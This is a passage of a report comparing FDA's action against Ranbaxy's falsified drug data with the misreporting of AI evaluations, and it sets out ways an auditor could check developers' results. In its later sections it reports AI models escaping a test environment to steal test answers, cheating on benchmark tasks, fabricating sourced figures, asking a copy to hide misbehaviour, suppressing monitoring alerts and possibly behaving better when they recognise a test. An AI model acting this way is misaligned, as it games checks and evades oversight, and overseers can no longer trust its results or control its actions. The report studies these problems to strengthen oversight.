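FDA first extended the decree to Ranbaxy's plant at Mohali, in northern India. Inspectors had found that the plant did not adequately investigate manufacturing problems, according to CPhI Online's *FDA Prohibits Manufacture of FDA-Regulated Drugs from Ranbaxys Mohali, India, Plant*. In September 2013 FDA ordered the plant to stop making drugs for the United States and issued an import alert. The alert blocked 11 drugs, according to AP's *FDA halts drugs from top Indian drugmaker's plant* (2013).

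FDA acted much faster in the next case, at the Toansa ingredients plant. Inspectors handed over their Form 483 on January 11, 2014, and FDA banned the plant's products on January 23. The agency did not have to send a warning letter and wait for a reply, or negotiate with the company, because Ranbaxy had agreed two years earlier that an inspection finding would be enough for a ban. The ban also covered more than an import alert would. Fierce Pharma reports that Ranbaxy could no longer sell drugs in the United States that contained Toansa ingredients, even if its own factory in New Jersey had made them.

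| Plant | Form 483 | Order to stop | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohali | September 11 and December 7, 2012 | September 12, 2013 | 9 months after the second form |
| Toansa | January 11, 2014 | January 23, 2014 | 12 days |

The decree let FDA move quickly, but it does not fully explain the speed of the ban at Toansa, because it was already in force when inspectors visited Mohali. The findings at Toansa were worse. Staff there had retested failed materials until they passed, while the published findings at Mohali concerned poor procedures. FDA may also have been more willing to act by 2014, after the guilty plea and Eban's account of the agency's earlier delays.

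### The approval of generic Lipitor

Ranbaxy's generic Lipitor (atorvastatin) brought in $600 million in early sales, more than the whole settlement cost, though not all of that was profit. The company had applied to make the drug at an Indian plant that FDA later blacklisted, and Pink Sheet reports that the application was first based on data from Paonta Sahib. FDA let Ranbaxy move production to an American plant that was not under investigation. It approved the drug in November 2011, and Ranbaxy kept its 180 days of exclusivity.

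An FDA spokesman told Eban that the agency has to evaluate applications plant by plant, and that Ranbaxy's data problems had occurred at other plants. This is a good answer to doubts about the new factory, but not to doubts about the old data. FDA had said in 2009 that the AIP affected drugs made in the United States that relied on Paonta Sahib data, so Ranbaxy would have needed reliable new data as well as a different factory. Eban does not report what FDA concluded about the original data, and the decision may have been sounder than the spokesman's explanation.

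The timing is also open to criticism. Eban describes the approval as the government's trump card in its negotiations with Ranbaxy, but FDA granted it some weeks before the company signed the decree. The two sides may have agreed on the main terms by then. Delaying the approval could also have kept other makers' cheap copies off the market for as long as Ranbaxy held its claim to exclusivity.

In November 2012 Ranbaxy recalled millions of its atorvastatin pills after finding tiny glass particles in some of them. FDA let it resume sales the following March and said the approval process had not caused the problem. The glass was a manufacturing fault, so it does not show whether the doubts about the original data were justified.

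### Whether FDA acted too slowly

FDA told Eban that it had "acted appropriately within the scope of its authority" on the evidence it had at the time. In 2008 its commissioner defended the agency by saying that the samples had met their specifications, but an import alert does not require a failed sample. If FDA applied the same standard in 2006 as in the alert that Rediff quotes, it could have stopped shipments from Paonta Sahib that June, when it concluded that the plant was violating GMP.

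FDA had more evidence by September 2008, including findings from inspections of Dewas and Batamandi earlier that year. It said it had needed substantial time to evaluate this evidence because the findings and Ranbaxy's lengthy replies were technically complex. That evaluation accounts for about six of the 31 months. FDA continued to approve some of the company's drugs during the 31 months. In the spring of 2006, Rivera-Martinez wrote to Thakur that his office was "under a lot of pressure" to approve Ranbaxy's copy of the cholesterol drug pravastatin within days, as another company's exclusivity ran out.

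The risk of a shortage can justify delaying a ban, since some patients are worse off with no drug than with one whose shelf life is uncertain. But in 2008 FDA found that other suppliers could replace every drug on the import alert except ganciclovir capsules, an antiviral for which Ranbaxy was the only American supplier. FDA generally let those capsules through and planned extra oversight. Supplies may have been tighter in 2006, but the 2008 findings suggest that FDA could have dealt with shortages by making exceptions. It took this approach at Toansa, where it imposed the ban first and reserved the right to relax it if an essential drug ran short.

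Critics also ask why FDA did not recall the drugs already in pharmacies. Nelson said that under its own rules FDA should have made Ranbaxy recall every product and resubmit every application. But the AIP only allows FDA to seek recalls and does not require it to. A recall would also have interrupted patients' treatment when FDA had no evidence of harm. Still, FDA was blocking new shipments while telling patients to keep taking the same drugs from existing supplies. The two decisions are consistent only if FDA considered the immediate danger small and meant the alert mainly to force the company to comply.

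FDA's decision to judge Ranbaxy plant by plant is harder to defend. In 2008 it said the company's other plants had met GMP standards when inspected, and in 2009 it applied the AIP only to data from Paonta Sahib. Ranbaxy later admitted false test dates for drugs from Dewas as well, and inspectors found serious faults at Gloversville, Mohali and Toansa. Back in 1991, FDA had justified suspending applications with no known faults by pointing out that firms with fraud in one application usually had it in others. Treating each plant separately is fairer to honest staff at the other plants, but it makes little sense when the company's management is under suspicion.

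Prosecutors charged no current or former Ranbaxy executives, whereas the task force that grew out of the 1989 scandal brought roughly 140 prosecutions of individuals, by Ritz's estimate. Most of Ranbaxy's senior managers worked in India, and a prosecution can fail when the defendant is abroad. Ritz recalled that one man indicted over the generic maker Quantum fled to Taiwan, that the United States could not extradite him, and that prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. Some Ranbaxy executives travelled through American airports, so distance was not a complete barrier. But prosecutors would still have had to prove what each executive knew, which is harder than proving that the company's reports were false.

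### Measures still in force

Sun Pharmaceutical completed its merger with Ranbaxy in March 2015 and took on both the plants and the decree. FDA let Mohali resume production for the United States on March 14, 2017, three and a half years after the ban. But on May 4, 2023, more than eleven years after the decree, the agency sent Sun a non-compliance letter about the same plant, according to FDA's list of its actions.

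Paonta Sahib is still under the AIP, according to FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List*, which was last changed in December 2021. Only eleven firms are on the list, and FDA believes five of them are out of business. One of those five is Superpharm, where investigators had found several batch records for the same lot number. Companies sometimes get off the list. Diagnostic Products, which FDA's device centre had added, took 18 months, and Hill Dermaceuticals, a Florida drug maker, took ten years.

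A plant can stay on the list long after it stops producing false data, because the company has to show that its old data are valid. Ranbaxy had no records of when many of its samples left their chambers. Its new owner may have found it easier to abandon the old applications and file new ones with data from other plants.

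## Misreported AI evaluation results

Ranbaxy tested its own drugs and sent FDA tables of results. AI developers similarly produce most of the evidence about their models' safety through AI evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The developer usually chooses which version of the model to test, how many attempts it gets and how to score them. It also chooses the harness (the software, prompts and tools through which the model runs) and then publishes a summary.

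### How a developer produces its safety evidence

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, follows its own policy, the Preparedness Framework. Its staff test new models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and decide whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of risk, each of which calls for particular safeguards. The company publishes its decisions with the model in a safety report called a system card. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, lists all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in the ability to improve AI itself. The developer usually keeps most of the transcripts and logs behind such a card, as Ranbaxy kept its raw data.

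Interpreting even a single figure can require details of how the test was run. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases and Astra in 0 percent. Astra's result is more reassuring if the test included many cases. After 50 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6 percent (at 95 percent confidence), while 1,000 such runs would lower that limit to 0.3 percent. OpenAI specified that Sol ran without its production safeguards, and the comparison is fair only if Astra did too.

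Outside testers provide a partial check. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, evaluated Sol in June 2026. According to METR (2026), OpenAI supplied access to the model and its raw reasoning, a guide to setting up the harness, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood that this review was only meant to protect confidential information, and said the review had not changed any of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

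### Five ways to misreport an evaluation

A published result can be wrong or misleading for several reasons, most of which have a counterpart in the drug cases:

| Fault | Example in AI | Counterpart in drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a version other than the one released | A developer tests a model with extra safety training and releases one without it | Bolar sent its laboratory the brand-name drug |
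| Reporting the best of many runs | A developer runs a test 20 times and publishes only the most flattering result | Analysts repeated a test until the sample passed |
| Leaving out test conditions | A developer reports that a model failed to carry out a cyberattack, but not that it had no hacking tools | Ranbaxy did not mention that it had refrigerated its samples |
| Scoring errors | A scoring program counts a stolen answer as a solution | Ranbaxy's staff copied results incorrectly |
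| Invented results | A developer publishes a score for a test that nobody ran | Ranbaxy submitted test data for which no samples existed, according to the US government |

A developer could make any of the first four mistakes honestly, but could hardly invent a result by accident. Using an unusual version or harness isn't misreporting if the developer tells readers about it.

A company competing on a leaderboard wants a high score, but on a test of dangerous abilities it may prefer a low one, which it can get by allowing the model too few attempts. If a model has a 10 percent chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt, it has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A developer that reports only the 10 percent figure accurately describes a single attempt but understates the risk from an attacker who can try ten times.

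### Llama 4 on LMArena

The best-known case of a developer testing a different version from the one it released involves a popularity ranking, not a safety test. On LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, members of the public put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. The version listed second on the leaderboard, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had customised to appeal to human voters.

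After users raised questions, LMArena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests and added the downloadable version to the site. LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, in a statement reproduced by the independent researcher Simon Willison (2025). The downloadable version did much worse. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it finished below older models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reproduces a user's post that put it in 32nd place.

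Meta told The Verge that it experimented with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. As heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, LMArena had not expressly forbidden customised models, and Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". But Meta had not said that the result did not apply to the model people could download. The disclosure was not clear enough for Willison, an experienced reader, who told The Verge that he was kicking himself for not reading the small print (article archived by the AI Incident Database).

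A rumour also spread that Meta had trained its models on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at the company, denied it. In January 2026, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reports. LeCun was leaving to start his own company and may have wanted to distance himself from Llama 4. Still, his account supports the complaint about switched versions and suggests that the practice went beyond LMArena. It does not confirm the rumour about training or show that anyone invented a score.

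LMArena promised to update its rules. The policy that LMArena (2025) published in September limits the leaderboard to models that are generally available.

### Choosing the best of many versions

Later in April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a developer could privately test several versions of a model on LMArena and publish only the score of the one it preferred. Ordinary users could not have seen this. In contests from January to March, the paper identified 27 private models that Meta had tested shortly before releasing Llama 4, and ten that Google had tested.

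This can raise a score even if all the versions are equally good, because votes vary by chance. The researchers submitted the same model twice without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

If a developer submits *N* identical models, the highest score will exceed their true level by about

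gain = *s* × *m*(*N*),

where *s* is the standard error of one score and *m*(*N*) is the average maximum of *N* random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.56 for two models, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The scores in the experiment had margins of error of about 21 points either way, which makes *s* about 10.7. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical models would gain about 21 points through luck alone.

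In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed much of the study and said that the identical models' scores were within their margins of error. That is true, but a developer that publishes the best of many scores is taking advantage of this random variation. LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink to zero as new votes came in. This estimate fits the formula if *s* is about 5, which is plausible because more votes make each score more precise.

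LMArena had a better case against the claim that private testing could add 100 points. That figure came from a simulation in which the researchers chose how much the models varied. The paper is also inconsistent, giving a gain of 100 points for ten versions in one place and 50 points for 20 in another.

Singh and colleagues also wrote that LMArena let only a few favoured companies test many versions of their models. LMArena replied that any developer could do so if LMArena had capacity, and that it had helped Cohere, a smaller AI company, test nine models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere and so had a commercial interest in the dispute, though they disclosed that their company had submitted models.

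Willison was disappointed that LMArena did not address how developers could discard their worse scores in its reply on Twitter. In its longer response, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had received 2,000 new votes. That should remove much of the luck from the final score, but the public still wouldn't see the results of the other versions.

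### Disputes over OpenAI's safety claims

In 2026 critics accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, and misleading the public about its tests. The first dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February and the first it treated as High risk in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place safeguards that the framework requires at that level and that are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research.

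The allegation had legal weight because a California law, SB 53, had just taken effect. It requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and forbids misleading statements about compliance (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards applied only if a model combined High cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

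OpenAI said GPT‑5.3‑Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that its internal experts agreed. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. In its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the company cautiously treated the model as High risk in cybersecurity without definitive evidence. It was less cautious about autonomy, using uncertain evidence to conclude that it did not need more safeguards. Nolan reports an allegation of missing safeguards, not made-up test results. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

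A second dispute followed in July, after two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had classed as High, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* that several safety experts argued the models had reached the Critical level, at which the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

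A model can reach the Critical level by carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal and no human guidance. It can also qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading covered the July attack, but he accepted that the phrase about severity left room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions about the threshold and promised a technical report. In August it said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. A threshold this vague allows a developer to report its tests accurately and still choose the lower risk level.

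On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleged in a press release, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the company had misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, his office says that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight during experimental tests but missed or ignored signs that its AI agents had escaped, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its inquiries.

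An OpenAI spokesman said the lawsuit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI developer had identified, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If Bonta is right, OpenAI misdescribed its test conditions, but that would not mean it made up the scores.

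As of November 2026, nobody has publicly proven that an AI developer invented a safety result. This is only modestly reassuring, because outsiders seldom see the logs that would reveal one, and Able Laboratories reported false drug results for more than two years before inspectors found them. According to the blogger Zvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". Robinson was well placed to judge how OpenAI handled its evidence, but he was criticizing carelessness, not alleging fabrication.

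### How much test conditions can change a result

Two evaluations from 2026 show how much a developer could hide by leaving out test conditions. In both, the testers published the conditions along with the results, so neither is a case of misreporting.

The first is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which a model has to work out the rules and goals without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested Astra with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort:

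| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 percent | 98.6 percent |
| Extra high | 59.3 percent | 98.4 percent |
| High | 54.8 percent | 99.9 percent |
| Medium | 38.6 percent | 98.4 percent |
| Low | 17.5 percent | 98.0 percent |
| None | 35.2 percent | 96.7 percent |

The usual headline figures, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, are each the best of six results and come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap between harnesses ranges from about 36 to 81 points. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80 percent on a test of dangerous abilities, a gap this large could allow the developer to avoid those safeguards by choosing the weaker harness.

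The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models because it gives them all the same conditions. But customers and attackers can use the features that OpenAI built for its model. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported large gains for Sol from keeping its reasoning and condensing conversations. For a safety test, the stronger harness is usually the better choice, because a weak one can make a dangerous model look harmless.

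ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, but readers can easily lose track of the labels. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, though Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage made this mistake.

METR's evaluation of Sol depended on a scoring decision. METR estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol often cheated. In one software task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer, and in others it submitted work designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

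| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of its tasks |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same model behaviour. Excluding the cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the middle interval is so wide. Counting cheating as failure could understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly.

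METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models partly on the general trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Its independent judgement therefore relied in part on the developer's own results.

### False reports and models that recognise tests

A developer can also report a test accurately and still give the public the wrong impression, because some models may recognise a test and behave better than they would in ordinary use. Comparing the report with the developer's own records should reveal falsification, but it won't reveal this problem, because the records will match the report even though neither predicts how the model behaves elsewhere.

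METR found that Sol was often aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Engadget describes further cases that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. One model could not find earnings figures for a California county, so it made them up and attributed them to a legitimate source. Another needed a web page to support its answer, so it uploaded the answer to the internet and cited that page.

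More serious claims come from unnamed sources. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too …*, the news site Axios reported in November that some unreleased models had given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

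The two problems can overlap. If a developer knows that its model recognises a test and publishes the good result without saying so, it has left out an important test condition. A developer that uses AI models to run or score its evaluations could unknowingly publish a figure that a model invented.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous behaviour. But it said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra scored 0 percent on OpenAI's test, after Sol's 48 percent, which could mean that the model's behaviour had really improved or that it had learned what testers were looking for. METR wrote that ordinary testing before release cannot rule out the second possibility, and that checking for it would require deep access to the developer's internal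 systems.

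## How an on-site check of AI evaluation results would work

An inspector could check an AI evaluation in much the way that FDA's investigators checked drug studies. The inspector would get hold of the model that the developer tested, test it again, and compare the published result with the developer's own files. Each drug record has a rough counterpart, though developers keep some of them only by choice:

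| In a drug plant | At an AI developer | What exists today | What a rule would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained sample | A saved copy of the tested model, with a cryptographic fingerprint | Saved copies | A fingerprint lodged with an outsider before the test |
| Raw data | Complete logs of every run | Many transcripts, though outsiders can't tell how complete they are | A duty to keep every run, including abandoned ones |
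| Equipment log | Job records from the computing cluster | Almost certainly some records, for scheduling and billing | A minimum period for keeping them and a right to see them |
| Audit trail | Histories of who opened, changed or deleted results | A common feature of storage and code systems, if the developer turns it on | Individual logins, and logs that staff cannot edit |
| Staff interviews | The same | Interviews with staff whom the developer approves | Private interviews and protection from dismissal |

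The best public evidence of what a developer keeps comes from OpenAI's agreements with four outside research groups in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the groups may see model checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training), source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems. One of the four, the nonprofit lab Transluce, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff may read many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. Neither account mentions cluster records or access histories. OpenAI very likely has both, because it needs to know who is using its many computers, but it has not publicly promised to show them to anyone.

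### Fingerprinting the model

A developer makes a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, by running the model's file through a standard formula that produces a short string of characters. Changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same fingerprint. An inspector can therefore recalculate it to check whether the saved model is the one the developer registered, and whether customers are using that model. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about how the model works, so the developer could safely publish it.

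Someone outside the company needs to receive the model's fingerprint before the test. Bolar replaced its study capsules two days before FDA collected them, and a developer that held the only copy of the fingerprint could similarly replace the model and calculate a new fingerprint. Even with an outside copy, the developer could register one model and test another, but rerunning the test on the registered model might then give a different result.

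The developer would also have to fingerprint the harness, any hidden instructions or safety filters, and settings such as the number of attempts, because all of these affect the score. Some mismatches would have innocent explanations. For example, developers often compress a model before release to make it cheaper to run, which changes the file. The inspector would then need to repeat the test on the compressed version.

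### Reading the logs

For each attempt, a complete log would contain the task, the fingerprints, everything the model wrote and did, the score and the time. The inspector could count the attempts, recalculate the overall result and read some transcripts to check the scoring. If 1 percent of 10,000 attempts have the wrong score, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, although the inspector would still have to recognise the error.

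AI transcripts can be as hard to get through as the boxes of paper in the generic drug cases. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), a critical article in Mother Jones, whose publisher has sued the company. The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers."

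Access histories have the same weaknesses as audit trails in drug laboratories, such as shared logins and logs that someone can switch off. AI models may add another weakness by interfering with monitoring. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to the state's lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A developer should therefore store access histories where neither the evaluation staff nor the models can alter them.

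### Interviewing staff

Employees can explain a gap in the logs or mention a test that left no record. OpenAI lets Apollo Research, an assessor that studies deceptive behaviour in models, speak only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

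Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Requiring confirmation guards against publishing gossip as fact, but an employee with evidence of a false result would know that OpenAI might soon hear about the conversation.

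In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account, and the public evidence does not settle who is right. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, other employees may hesitate to talk to an inspector unless they have clear legal protection.

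### Rerunning 50 tasks

Suppose a developer reports that its model completes 4 percent of a set of 1,000 dangerous tasks. An inspector draws 50 of them at random, reruns them on the registered model and raises an alarm if the model completes five or more. If the true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of an alarm is

P(alarm) = 1 − Σ C(50, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(50 − *k*),

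where the sum runs from *k* = 0 to 4, and C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 50 tasks succeed. If the report is true, the inspector expects two successes and has about a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the true rate is 20 percent, the inspector expects ten successes and the alarm sounds about 98 percent of the time.

The test is much weaker against a smaller lie. With 500 reruns and an alarm at 28 successes, the inspector can keep the same false alarm rate and catch far more:

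| True success rate | Chance of an alarm with 50 reruns | Chance of an alarm with 500 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percent (the report is true) | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| 8 percent | 37 percent | 98 percent |
| 10 percent | 57 percent | Over 99 percent |
| 20 percent | 98 percent | Over 99 percent |

For the larger rerun, the inspector would need several thousand tasks or would have to repeat some. Repeating tasks can cause more false alarms. If the inspector ran ten tasks five times each, and the model got the same result on a task every time, one passed task would be enough to set off the alarm. The false alarm rate would then be 34 percent instead of 5 percent.

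A single alarm is also a poor basis for an accusation. If five of 100 such reports conceal a true rate of 20 percent, the inspector should expect about five alarms from the false reports and another five from the 95 honest ones. Running 50 fresh tasks after each alarm would help, because an honest report has only about a 0.25 percent chance of triggering both alarms, compared with 96 percent for a report that conceals a 20 percent rate as 4 percent. The inspector should then compare the new transcripts with the original logs, because the developer may have updated the harness in the meantime, which would explain a higher score without any dishonesty.

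The computing is cheap. If an attempt uses eight chips for half an hour, 50 attempts take 200 chip-hours, or $600 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. Tasks that need a human expert to score them would cost more.

### What a rerun misses

A rerun cannot show how many other tests the developer ran. If the developer tried 20 harnesses and published only the lowest score, the inspector would use the same weak harness and get the same low score. With a small test, a developer can also get a low score by chance, by repeating the test and publishing the lowest result. If a model with a true success rate of 10 percent attempts the same 50 tasks 20 times, and the attempts are independent, there is a 91 percent chance that at least one of the 20 scores will be 4 percent or lower.

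Cluster records could expose these extra runs. On the same assumptions as before, one pass through 1,000 tasks takes 4,000 chip-hours. If the job records list 80,000 chip-hours of evaluations on that model, the developer would have to explain the other 76,000. Some may come from crashed runs or unrelated tests, so the inspector would match each job to a log and ask the developer about any job without a log.

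The inspector would need records of individual jobs, not just the cluster's total use. The hidden tests' 76,000 chip-hours would take a cluster of 100,000 chips about 46 minutes, so they would barely affect a monthly total. A developer could also mislabel evaluation jobs or run them on servers that handle many other requests. If the developer rents its computers, the cloud company's bills provide a second record that the developer cannot rewrite, much as suppliers' delivery records did in the generic drug cases.

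A poorly chosen task set is harder to detect. Suppose the model completed 200 of 1,000 tasks, and the developer then dropped 167 of those 200. The model's score would fall from 20 percent to 4, since it completed 33 of the remaining 833, and every rerun drawn from the new set would confirm the lower score. An access history for the task list could show the deletions. But if the developer left out the dangerous tasks from the start, the inspector would have to notice that they were missing and bring other dangerous tasks. Transluce can use some of its own evaluations on OpenAI's models, which would help.

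A rerun also does not show how the model behaves outside the test. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research stressed this limit to NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A model that recognises the test, or that its developer has trained to fail it, will probably fail again when the inspector reruns it.

### Legal powers in December 2026

The European Commission has the broadest formal powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a developer, which could include run logs. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either to investigate risks across the EU or to judge compliance when the documents are not enough. For these evaluations, it can require access to the model through the developer's programming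 interface or other technical means, including source code. Neither article expressly lets officials enter a developer's offices, so these powers resemble FDA's power to request data more than its power to inspect a plant.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to meet its obligations under the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53. Under SB 53, large developers must publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. They must also report to a state agency, normally every three months, on risks from using their models internally, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). These requirements don't oblige developers to hand over the logs behind the results.

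California's attorney general can subpoena records, but his dispute with OpenAI suggests that this can be slow. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it has engaged constructively with his office. The complaint relies on state law against unfair competition and public nuisances, not on SB 53. FDA could refuse to approve a drug if a company kept inspectors out, but California has no comparable approval to withhold.

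New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Developers will have to publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a basic report that includes the release date, languages and intended uses. This information would not help an inspector much.

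Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, starting in 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that an outside auditor must assess each large developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls every year. The auditor gets all necessary materials, but no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The developer must keep the unredacted report while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

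McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the developer pays the auditor, though the fee cannot depend on the findings. An auditor could also confirm, without rerunning any tests, that a developer followed its own evaluation procedure. Illinois does require developers to publish machine-readable summaries of their risk assessments, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says should make their claims easier to verify.

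State lawmakers weakened some of the penalties and protections in these laws before they took their present form. California lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York cut its maximum for a first violation by the same amount, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* describes who may receive an employee's report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the three states' laws, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the New York law's sections.

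| Law | Maximum penalty for false statements | Protection for whistleblowers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
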